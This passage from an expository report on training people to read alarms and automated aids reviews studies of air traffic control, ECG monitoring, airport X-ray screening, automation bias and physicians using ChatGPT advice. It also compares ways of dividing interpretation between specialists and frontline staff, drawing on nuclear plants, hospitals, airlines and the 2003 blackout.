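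The FAA researchers warned that so many nuisance alerts might make controllers less sensitive to real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in radar tracks from 497 conflict alerts at five facilities, and classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones, respond to them late, or lose separation between aircraft. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent" and that controllers often responded before the alert.

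The most plausible explanation is that controllers don't depend on the alert to find a conflict, because they watch the aircraft on radar all the time and usually know about a problem already. The students in the laboratory had a gauge that was hard to read and another task to attend to, so they needed the alert much more. If this is right, job knowledge protects people from the effects of false alarms when they can see the danger for themselves, but would protect them less when an alarm depends on a calculation they can't check, as many leak alarms do.

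The field result comes from only five facilities, though, and they may have differed in traffic or staffing as well as in false alerts. About half of the alerts were true, a far larger share than in the hospital or West African figures. The sample also contained only about 260 true alerts, and a controller's failure to respond to a real warning could be disastrous yet too rare to appear among them.

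### Teaching people the arithmetic

People can calculate predictive value much more easily when they get counts instead of percentages. "Of 10,000 items, 10 are dangerous" is a natural frequency, a count that includes the base rate. The reader can work out how many alarms come from the 10 dangerous items and how many from the 9,990 safe ones. With percentages, the reader has to know that the 95% and the 5% apply to groups of very different sizes.

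Most people still get problems of this kind wrong when they are given counts instead of probabilities. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found in a meta-analysis that 24% of people solved them with counts (natural frequencies), compared with 4% with probabilities. Many people convert the counts back into probabilities and then make mistakes. Medical students gained more from counts, improving by an average of 37 percentage points across several more complicated types of problem.

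Training can teach people to convert probabilities into frequencies themselves. Researchers had earlier reported little success in teaching Bayesian reasoning, the updating of a probability in light of new evidence. *Teaching Bayesian reasoning in less than two hours* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 2001) describes a computer tutorial that trains people to make this conversion instead of inserting probabilities into a formula. In other experiments, people who learned the method on simple problems could apply it to harder ones. They reached the right answer 81% of the time when combining two pieces of evidence, and 40% of the time when one piece of evidence could take three values.

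The first of those results is encouraging for alarm readers, who often need to combine two signals. But solving a written problem is much easier than judging an alarm at work, because the base rate and error rates are given and nobody is waiting for a decision. Nobody seems to have tested natural-frequency training on working control-room operators, so its effect on their responses to real alarms is unknown. Operators would also need to be retested on the calculation, as with other rarely used skills.

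Such a course would also have to cover the threshold for acting. Someone who learns only that 98% of alarms are false has a good reason to ignore them. The employer should work out the costs and set the thresholds beforehand, because an operator can't be expected to estimate the cost of a burst pipeline while the alarm is sounding.

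## What trials of training have found

Studies of training people to read machine outputs usually measure what they know when the course ends. Some also test how accurately people read the outputs, and a few examine whether the training reduced harm. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. In a trial across 17 hospitals, nurses' knowledge of heart monitoring improved and then slipped back within 15 months, but they were still reading the monitors more accurately than before the training.

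### Nurses and heart monitors

An electrocardiogram (ECG) monitor displays the electrical activity of a patient's heart and sounds an alarm if the rhythm looks dangerous. The nurse has to attach the electrodes in the right places, recognise the rhythm and know which patients need which kind of monitoring. The American Heart Association published standards for this work in 2004. The PULSE trial tested a programme for putting the standards into practice in 65 cardiac units (Funk, Fennie and colleagues, *Association of Implementation of Practice Standards for Electrocardiographic Monitoring With Nurses' Knowledge*, 2017).

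The programme combined an interactive online course with efforts to change how each unit worked. ScienceBlog's *Nurses’ Implementation of ECG Monitoring Practice Standards Improve Quality of Care* explains that "nurse champions" on each unit led these efforts. They reinforced what the course had taught and made sure it reached every shift.

One group of hospitals received the programme first, and the other served as a comparison until its turn. The researchers took measurements at the start, after the first group's turn and after the second's, 15 months apart. They tested 3,013 nurses with 20 questions, observed the care of 4,587 patients and examined the records of 95,884 admissions.

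| Outcome | Soon after the programme | 15 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' knowledge | Improved | Gain lost |
| Quality of care, including electrode placement and accurate reading of rhythms | Improved on most measures | Gain lasted |
| Heart attacks in hospital | Fell | Reduction lasted |
| Deaths, and failure to survive a cardiac arrest | No significant fall | No significant fall |

Only the hospitals that went first could show whether a gain lasted, because the final measurement came soon after the second group's turn.

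Nurses went on giving better care even after forgetting material from the course. ScienceBlog attributes the lasting gains to a change in the culture of the units, which would fit the champions' role. Nurses also place electrodes and read common rhythms on every shift, so daily work may have preserved those skills while they forgot facts they rarely used. Every unit received the course and the champions together, so PULSE can't separate these explanations from each other or from the effect of the course. It also doesn't show whether a hospital would get the same gains from the course alone.

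The evidence that the programme prevented harm is weaker. Even if it had no effect on patients, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one of the three outcomes would change significantly, for better or worse, assuming the outcomes were independent. But the programme could plausibly have reduced heart attacks. Nurses improved their monitoring of the ST segment, a part of the trace that can shift when the heart muscle is short of blood, and an early warning would give doctors more time to treat the patient.

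More recent ECG courses have also raised test scores. In *The effectiveness of an online educational program on nurses’ electrocardiogram interpretation skills*, nurses' average score rose from 46.5 to 66.2 after an online course. There was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain may come from taking a similar test twice. *Nationwide Evaluation of an Eight-Week Interactive Online Electrocardiogram Training Program for Nurses* reports that nurses knew more and recognised lethal rhythms better after the training. Neither result shows whether patients benefited. Laura Sumner, a nurse practitioner, pointed out in 2012 that there was little evidence to support the content of nurses' training in reading heart rhythms, and higher scores on tests of that content don't provide that evidence.

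### Airport screeners and rare threats

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb at work, so they are a good group for testing whether training can make up for missing experience. Hofer and Schwaninger distinguish knowing what prohibited items look like in an X-ray image from coping with a difficult image, such as one where other objects cover the item. They expected this knowledge to depend heavily on training, and coping with difficult images to depend more on aptitude.

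A six-month study at two mid-size European airports compared training software for screeners. Some screeners used X-Ray Tutor, a program that adapts to each trainee. It starts with threats seen from easy angles in uncluttered bags. As the trainee improves, it rotates the threats, covers them with other objects and fills the bags with more items. After each image, it shows trainees whether they were right and highlights any threat. The other screeners used conventional programs with fewer threat images, fixed combinations of threats and bags, and no adjustment to the trainee. Both groups were meant to train for about 20 minutes a week.

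All the screeners judged 256 images before the training and again after three and six months. Half the images contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. Half of these items were in X-Ray Tutor's library, and the other half weren't but had similar shapes. The researchers' scoring took account of both the threats found and the harmless bags rejected, so screeners couldn't improve their scores just by rejecting more bags.

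The table gives the improvement after three months as an effect size, which is the change measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Airport and software | Items in X-Ray Tutor's library | Similar items outside the library |
|---|---|---|
| First airport, X-Ray Tutor (97 screeners) | 1.19 | 0.92 |
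| First airport, conventional (112 screeners) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Second airport, X-Ray Tutor (84 screeners) | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| Second airport, conventional (79 screeners) | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The screeners using X-Ray Tutor had by then practised for a little over four hours in total and seen roughly 2,000 to 4,000 images. They made their largest gains on bombs, the threat that the job had given them the least chance to learn about. Before the training, all the groups detected bombs much less well than guns, but after six months the X-Ray Tutor groups detected bombs slightly better. Screeners probably knew guns well already, because guns have a distinctive shape and toy guns turn up at checkpoints.

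The gains on bombs were measured only for bombs with all the usual parts, such as a detonator, wires and a power source. Gains on knives were smaller, perhaps because knives are small and have few distinctive features.

*Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners* reports a similar pattern among 97 screeners who trained for two periods of about four months. They also became faster at responding to images containing a threat. All of them received the training, so the two-airport comparison is better evidence that the software caused the improvement.

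That comparison has weaknesses too. The test used almost the same screen layout as X-Ray Tutor, which may have given X-Ray Tutor's users an advantage. The researchers could check those users' training times in the program's records, but relied on employers' reports for the other screeners. The programs also differed in so many ways that the comparison can't show which feature mattered. The results do suggest that 20 minutes of computer-based training a week can achieve very little if the material is poor.

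It is also uncertain how far the learning transfers. The items outside the library closely resembled those inside it, so screeners may have learned particular shapes rather than what bombs in general look like. Smith and colleagues found in 2005 that people's performance dropped sharply when new images from the same categories replaced the ones they had trained on. A test of whether people can recognise an unfamiliar kind of bomb needs to use one that doesn't resemble anything in the course.

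People searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. They may need stronger evidence before they report something, or they may search less carefully, and knowing what a bomb looks like won't help a screener who stops searching too soon. Half the images in the screeners' test contained a threat, so a high score doesn't show how well the same person would find a single bomb among hundreds of thousands of harmless bags.

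Several airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images of real luggage while screeners work. This makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback they wouldn't otherwise get. The idea is older than airport screening. By 1964, people had often suggested adding artificial signals to the real ones that radar monitors and factory inspectors watched. An employer could do the same with items sent to a reviewer, but a false alarm in a live control room would be dangerous if the operator shut down the plant, so such alarms are safer in a simulator.

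### Warning people about automation bias

Automation bias can lead people who use an automated aid to make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid gave no alert, and a commission error is following the aid's advice when it is wrong.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, under different instructions. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error, so a second person at the same screen didn't provide an independent check.

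One likely reason for the difference is that wrong advice arrives at a definite moment, when a trained person can remember to check it. When a system fails to raise an alarm, nothing prompts a check, so the person has to keep checking the instruments while everything seems normal. Bainbridge thought people couldn't keep up that kind of watching for long.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka on the same line of research, compares how people responded to identical events with and without an aid. It attributes these omission errors to the presence of the aid, not to a general tendency towards complacency. Taking the aid away would prevent the errors, but when the aid worked properly, people who had it responded correctly 88.67% of the time, compared with 83.68% for people without it.

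Experience doesn't seem to reliably prevent errors in using automation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into omission and commission errors. More experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

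The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that hadn't appeared. A trainer who asks people afterwards whether they checked the instruments may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer. Records of which displays they opened are more reliable.

### Practising with automation that fails

A trainer can tell people that an automated aid sometimes fails, or let it fail while they use it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two methods in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Equipment sometimes leaked, became blocked or gave false readings. The aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested how to deal with it. The operator could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes.

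The researchers analysed the results of 23 engineering students, none of whom had used the simulation before. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for an hour while ten faults occurred. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For one group, the aid worked perfectly. For the other group, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told the students after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected them.

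All the students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% (about 8 of 10) also failed to detect this fault in time, compared with 18.2% (about 2 of 11) of those who had experienced missed alarms in practice. The samples were tiny, but the difference is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01).

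Before the aid's first failure, students with experience of missed alarms clicked on about 19 items of information a minute while no alarm was showing, compared with about 14 in the other group. This practice therefore changed how people behaved during quiet periods, which a warning alone may not do.

The aid also missed the 13th fault. This time, 22.2% of the students who had only received a warning overlooked it, close to the 18.2% in the other group. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure of the aid what they hadn't learned from the warning. In a pipeline control room, though, such a failure could lead to a major leak, so it is much safer for operators to learn this on a simulator.

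For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. In all, 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had made students check for them, but this checking didn't extend to diagnoses.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the opposite pattern. Trainees who encountered wrong diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they didn't check any more often when the aid was silent.

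| Training | What improved | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction about automation bias (Skitka and colleagues) | Fewer people followed wrong advice | People still missed problems when the aid gave no alert |
| Practice with wrong diagnoses (Manzey, Bahner and Hueper) | People checked diagnoses more thoroughly | They didn't check more often when there was no alarm |
| Practice with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | More people noticed the first missed fault | Most people still accepted a wrong diagnosis |

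These effects are narrow, which is partly good news because people can distrust one function of an aid without distrusting all of it. But training has to include every important way the aid can fail, because showing trainees one failure can't be relied on to make them generally vigilant.

Trainees also need to understand the readings they check. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of the students who accepted it had just looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A course that taught only the habit of checking would probably not have helped these students, who needed practice in working out what the readings would look like if the diagnosis were true.

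*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on both problems, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is right if "prevented" means eliminated, since none of these methods removed every error. But reducing missed faults from 80% to 18.2% would be well worth doing in most control rooms, if the result holds for professional operators and larger groups.

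The experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last, because the students took the test soon after their practice with the aid. Three of the 14 faults also involved a failure of the aid, while real operators might go for months without seeing one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. This gives some hope that a few well-chosen failures could outweigh many uneventful hours, but an experiment of this kind can't show whether they still would after a year of uneventful work.

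### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

AI models can now give a diagnosis in fluent prose, with reasons. Even with simpler aids, Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of how far physicians defer to ChatGPT. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

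Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages probably understate the harm from a wrong recommendation. Only half of the cases in the flawed group contained an error, so if its physicians did as well as the comparison group on the other half, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

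In the trial, wrong advice still affected physicians who had completed 20 hours of training. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Physicians without the training might have scored far lower, or exactly the same.

A second trial, with physicians in Pakistan, has the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians learned to use a language model, and the researchers then gave half of them access to one. Those with access scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. This is strong evidence that the model helped, but little evidence of what the training contributed, because both groups received it. The model alone also scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so they must have failed to use some of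 its good advice.

Doctors can therefore lose accuracy by trusting a model too little as well as too much. A course that only made them more suspicious might protect them from the planted errors but make them worse at diagnosis overall. They need to learn which advice to doubt, and they can't learn this from a general warning that models make mistakes.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored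 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light is a second check on ChatGPT's output, so its value depends on whether its errors are independent of ChatGPT's. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted, but they might be less useful against a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, because models with similar training data could make the same mistake. Everyone had already received training, so the improvement is also evidence that a better display can add to the benefit of training alone.

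To measure the effect of a course on AI, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to take it or not, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The three trials above don't do this. Medical education is beginning to include practice with AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then worked with a chatbot. Bahner's results suggest that such practice will be more useful if the chatbot sometimes gives students wrong advice and they find out afterwards.

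### Retraining and the choice of practice

Few trials follow people long enough to show how quickly they forget. The PULSE researchers tested knowledge soon after the programme and again 15 months later. The gain had disappeared by the second test, but it could have lasted anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year. Cleveland Clinic's *Research Delves into Nurses’ Retention of ECG Interpretation Knowledge* concludes from the clinic's eight-hour ECG course that nurses need continuing support. *Nurse knowledge, retention, and competency of cardiac rhythms* describes a project to find out when knowledge starts to decline after a simulated emergency, but it involved only seven nurses, too few to establish the timing for other nurses.

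The X-ray trials avoided the problem because screeners practised every week and researchers tested them while the training continued. The results support short, frequent sessions, but they don't show how long a screener could go without one.

US reactor operators can go two years between written examinations. If they forgot as fast as the nurses did, they would lose much of their knowledge before the next one, and the yearly operating test and the training in between would matter more. But operators and nurses learn different things and use them differently, so the comparison is only a reason to test sooner.

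The right interval between retraining sessions probably depends on how often people use the skill at work. Nurses read common heart rhythms every day and may need little retraining in them. A pipeline controller who sees a real leak once in a career needs to see leaks in training often enough to keep recognising them. Retraining everybody in everything once a year would waste time on common alarms and might still not be often enough for rare ones.

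Trainees did best when they practised on many varied examples and got feedback after each one. Someone learning to read event logs could work through dozens of short logs in which similar entries have different causes. Some of the logs should have no fault behind them. If every log contains a fault, trainees learn to expect one, and their scores will be a poor measure of how they read logs in routine work.

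The logs should also include missed alarms, wrong diagnoses and calculations that are no longer valid, since practice with one of these may not help with the others. Readers who need to judge how likely an alarm is to be true can use the natural-frequency method to calculate it. A course can reasonably begin with a lecture, which explains all of this quickly, but trainees also need to experience failures during the course, because the students who missed the first silent failure had already heard that the aid might fail.

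No trial has tested this whole combination on control-room staff, so an employer who adopts it should measure the results. The test should record whether staff find faults that weren't in the course, because a questionnaire about knowledge could miss both kinds of change seen in PULSE. Testing some staff after three months and others after six would show roughly when they begin to miss faults, and the employer could schedule the next session before then.

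## Ways of dividing the reading between specialists and frontline staff

Few people can run a process and also be expert in the instruments and software that report on it, so employers often split the reading between specialists and frontline staff. Enbridge, for example, had analysts interpret leak alarms for its controllers. A specialist can catch mistakes that a busy operator would miss. But the specialist may have no power to act on an output, leaving the decision to an operator who may not understand it.

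Nuclear plants, hospitals, airlines and electricity companies have divided the work in different ways:

| Arrangement | Who sees the raw output | Who interprets it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert adviser on the shift | Operators and adviser | Operators, with the adviser checking | Shift supervisor |
| Separate monitoring desk | Mainly the technicians at the desk | Technician, then nurse | Nurse and doctors |
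| Analysts after the event | Analysts | Analysts, with the crew's account | Airline managers |
| Staff who maintain the tool | Operators see alarms, computer staff see the state of the servers | Each group interprets its own screens | Operators run the process, computer staff choose repairs |

### An expert adviser on the shift

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the NRC required every US plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by 1 January 1980. The advisor needed a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent. The NRC wanted crews to get better at diagnosing and handling abnormal events.

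The advisor looks at the same panels as the operators but doesn't work the controls, so has time to check whether the readings make sense together while the operators follow their procedures. This works only if the advisor knows the plant's condition that day. Someone who comes in when an alarm sounds may know reactor physics very well but not know which pump is out for repair.

The NRC's *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1986) let plants either keep a separate advisor or give the role to one of the senior operators they already needed on each shift. The commission preferred the combined role and wanted the shift supervisor to fill it eventually. It encouraged plants that kept a separate advisor to have that person rotate with a shift, review the logs, train with the crew and take part in handovers.

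A supervisor with engineering training can act on a diagnosis without persuading anybody. But nobody else on the shift has the job of checking that diagnosis, and the supervisor will be busiest just when the plant behaves strangely. A separate advisor can avoid both problems, but only by staying out of the supervisor's other work.

At the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, the advisor was drawn into that work. On 28 March 2010, an electrical fault started a fire and the reactor shut down automatically. The NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010) describes how the pumps supplying cooling water to some important seals were drawing from an almost empty tank, and the automatic switch to another tank had failed. An operator tried to switch tanks by hand but left the pumps connected to the emptying one. The advisor noticed the error and the operator corrected it.

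Meanwhile steam was still flowing and cooling the reactor faster than the plant's limits allowed, and nobody on the crew recognised how fast. The inspectors concluded that working out which level of emergency to declare had distracted both the shift manager and the advisor from watching the plant. The cooling stopped after about 33 minutes, and only because an unexpected loss of power to some instruments closed the steam valves.

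Training had made the mistake easier. Two crew members told the NRC inspectors that they had expected the emergency injection of cooling water because the reactor was cooling much as it had on the simulator after the loss of a similar pump. But the simulated reactor had started at half power, and an injection is less likely when a reactor starts at full power. The crew assumed the cooling was normal and didn't look for evidence that it wasn't. An engineer who was free to watch the temperature might have questioned the comparison with the simulator.

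About four hours after the first fire, the operators tried to reset a protective relay while an alarm was still showing a fault in a transformer. This sent power back into damaged equipment and started a second fire. Technical staff at the plant's outage centre could have assessed the damage beforehand, but the shift manager didn't use them. Operators who rely on specialists have to know when to call one, and the unexplained alarm should have been reason enough.

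The NRC's *Operating Experience Smart Sample (OpESS) FY 2010-02* adds that the advisor had been on shift for only about a month and that two other crew members weren't in their usual positions. One incident with an inexperienced advisor is weak evidence against the whole arrangement, but it is better evidence that a plant should decide in advance whether the manager or the advisor will classify the emergency, so that the other can keep watching the reactor.

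Some future reactors may have no dedicated advisor. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC affirmed a voluntary alternative route to a licence. Under NRC guidance, applicants on this route must describe how engineering expertise will be available to staff on shift in all plant conditions. If a company met this requirement with an engineer available by phone, it would need one fewer person on each shift, but that engineer would probably not have noticed the wrongly connected pumps at Robinson.

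### A separate monitoring desk

In many hospitals, someone watches the heart monitors of patients in other rooms or buildings. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, calls this person a monitor watcher. Some hospitals use nurses, and others use technicians supervised by a registered nurse. Some smaller hospitals ask intensive care nurses to watch monitors for other units while caring for their own critically ill patients. Railways can run a similar monitoring desk for the trackside detectors that check passing trains.

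The technician, who can't see the patient, watches the ECG trace and decides whether an alarm warrants calling the nurse. A patient brushing his teeth, for example, can produce a trace that resembles a dangerous rhythm, and a nurse in the room can rule out that rhythm in seconds. But the nurse may never hear about a short burst of abnormal beats that stopped by itself unless the technician thinks it worth mentioning.

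The Cleveland Clinic moved its cardiac monitoring desk off site. The new unit watches patients who aren't critically ill, day and night, at the main campus and three regional hospitals, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives*. In 2016, JAMA published a study of the unit's first 13 months by Daniel Cantillon, the cardiologist who directed it, and his colleagues. According to Healio (2016), they argued that ordinary activity at a nursing station might distract the people watching monitors there, and that other duties might divide their attention.

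Cardiovascular Business reports that during the study the monitoring unit received orders for 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. This averaged about four notifications per patient and 17 a day for each nursing unit. The arrangement helped detect changes in heart rate or rhythm in 79% of patients within an hour of a call to the hospital's emergency team.

The 79% measures how well the unit detected problems in patients who turned out to need help. It doesn't measure how many of the 410,534 notifications were useful to the nurses who received them. A unit could raise the 79% by calling about every unusual heartbeat, but the nurses would soon be interrupted as often as they had been by the alarms. These figures also don't measure how accurately technicians read a trace, because a notification can arrive promptly and name the wrong rhythm.

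When the clinic introduced the off-site unit, it also introduced standard criteria for deciding which patients needed monitoring. Fierce Healthcare's *Off-site cardiac monitoring activates intervention one hour earlier* reports an early drop in monitored patients averaging 15.5% a week, with no fall in the number of patients in hospital. Monitoring fewer patients means fewer alarms, whoever is watching. Cantillon and colleagues found that the combination didn't compromise safety, but another hospital can't use their result to work out what it would gain from the off-site unit alone.

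Technicians at the Cleveland unit could notify the emergency team directly, without first finding a nurse. Cleveland Clinic's *Outside interest mounts, new algorithm promises scalability* claims that 93% of patients with a cardiac arrest survived when the unit did this. The percentage is hard to interpret without a comparable group. Arrests that a technician can recognise at once on a screen may be a kind that doctors can often reverse with an electric shock, so these patients might have done better than average anyway. Still, the direct call removes a step where a message can be held up, and there seems to be little reason to make a technician wait for a nurse who is busy in another room.

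According to Fierce Healthcare, the clinic held both the unit and the nurses accountable for monitoring. When responsibility is shared, each side can easily assume the other is dealing with the problem. Technicians need to have practised a rule for this, such as whom to call next if the nurse doesn't answer within a minute. They also have to learn the rhythms, the common causes of a false trace and which changes can't wait.

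Nurses on a ward with a monitoring desk still need to know common heart rhythms so they can question a technician's call that doesn't fit the patient in front of them. They also attach the electrodes, and a badly placed one gives the technician a misleading trace. A hospital should tell technicians afterwards what was wrong with the patients they called about. Otherwise, a technician might make calls for years without learning which ones were right.

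### Analysts who read the data afterwards

Airliners record measurements throughout each flight, and many airlines analyse them even when nothing has gone wrong. The industry calls this flight data monitoring or, in the United States, flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). Flight Safety Foundation (2004) defines its purpose as improving crew performance, training programmes and operating procedures, among other things. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes a voluntary US programme in which airlines share combined, anonymised data so that the agency can follow national trends. Elsewhere, non-punitive monitoring became an international standard for operators of some commercial transport aircraft in January 2005.

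Suppose the software flags a flight because the aircraft was descending too fast at 800 feet. The analyst can check the airspeed, engine power and flap setting, and can tell whether a faulty sensor might explain the reading. But the data don't show why the crew flew that way. An air traffic controller may have kept them high for too long, or they may have been about to abandon the landing. Airlines therefore commonly have a designated pilot, called the gatekeeper, who can find out which crew was flying and ask them, so the analyst usually doesn't need to know their names.

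A pilot who expects punishment has good reason to say as little as possible, and the airline then loses information that isn't in the data. The industry took this problem seriously before the FAA published its guidance, and Flight Safety Foundation quotes the view that questions of data protection had to be settled first. But withholding pilots' identities makes the data harder to interpret, since an analyst who doesn't know which flights had the same captain can't tell one pilot's habit from a problem with the approach to a particular airport. The gatekeeper can make that connection if the analyst knows to ask.

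This arrangement can't help the flight that produced the data. Its readers have plenty of time, but hindsight can mislead them, as it does other reviewers. They may judge a risky approach too kindly because they know the aircraft landed safely. The crew may also misremember what they saw, as pilots did in a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. The gatekeeper should therefore talk to the crew soon after the flight, and show them the data only after asking what they saw.

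Analysts in such a programme must understand flying well enough to know which flags to ask about. They must also know where each measurement comes from, since one badly chosen limit could flag hundreds of normal landings. The gatekeeper needs less of this knowledge but must be able to read the graphs and ask questions without suggesting the answer. Neither should decide alone that the crew made a mistake. If the same flag keeps appearing at the same airport, the airline may have to change the procedure.

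### Staff who maintain the tool

Computer staff may be the only people who know that the alarms have stopped working, even though they may never see an alarm themselves. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. It began in northern Ohio, where the electricity company FirstEnergy had lost its alarms almost two hours earlier.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs how the alarm software stalled while processing a single event. New data piled up, but the software issued no more alarms, and the system had no separate alarm to warn of the stall. When the main server failed, the stalled software moved automatically to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

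| Time | Event | Computer staff | Control-room operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software stalls | Unaware | Apparently unaware |
| 14:41 | Main server fails | Receive an automatic page | Hear nothing from computer staff |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | Receive another page and start work | Hear nothing from computer staff |
| 15:05 | First of three major lines fails | Still working on the servers | Receive no alarm |
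| 15:08 | Main server restarts | Believe they have fixed it | Hear nothing from computer staff |
| 15:32 | Second line fails | Unaware that alarms are still frozen | Receive no alarm |
| 15:41 | Third line fails | Unaware that alarms are still frozen | Receive no alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator reports the alarm problem | Learn that alarms aren't working | Know that alarms aren't working |

The rest of the control system was still collecting valid data for most of this time. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the screens by hand, although this would have been slow, especially while both servers were down and a screen could take up to 59 seconds to refresh rather than a few. Instead they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy, but a lack of alarms is good evidence of that only while the alarm system works.

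The operators had clues. Some of the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, but there is no sign that anyone noticed. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called about a line that had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant. AEP's information didn't depend on FirstEnergy's software, so it deserved much more weight than the empty alarm list. Training could have helped if the operators had practised with an alarm system that fails silently, as the students did in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

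It's less clear what the computer staff knew. FirstEnergy told the task force that the staff were unaware of the alarm problem until 15:42. The investigators thought the staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, but found no indication that they told the control room, either when they started work or after the restart. The staff may have believed that the restart at 15:08 had solved everything. That would explain why they said nothing afterward, but not why they said nothing in the quarter of an hour before.

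Their check after the restart was also too narrow. The diagnostics confirmed that the expected programs were running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. Somebody had to ask an operator whether alarms were arriving, and a test alarm and a phone call would have taken a minute or two.

A call at 14:54 would have given the operators 11 minutes before the first major line failed and more than an hour before the failures began to cascade across the region at about 16:06. It might not have prevented the blackout, because all three lines failed from touching overgrown trees and FirstEnergy didn't routinely check whether its grid could survive losing another line. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body responsible for the grid's reliability, blamed decisions and failures to act, and rejected the idea that "the alarm processor failed" was a cause. That's fair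 insofar as all software sometimes fails, but the failure to make this call was one of those failures to act, and it would have been the easiest to correct.

Computer staff need a list of what power grid operators lose when each server goes down, but they don't need to learn to run the grid. They should be required to phone the control room before they start a repair and again before they call it finished. Operators need to know how to recognize when the alarm system has failed and how to run the grid without it.

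### The minimum for each side

Operators must be able to challenge a specialist's reading, even if they couldn't have produced it themselves. They can ask what the instrument measured, what the specialist inferred, and what else could have caused the reading. They can also ask whether there is a second source that doesn't share the same sensor or software, and when somebody last confirmed that the tool was working. Asking helps even when operators have to take the answers on trust, because if the specialist can't answer, they learn that the reading is a guess.

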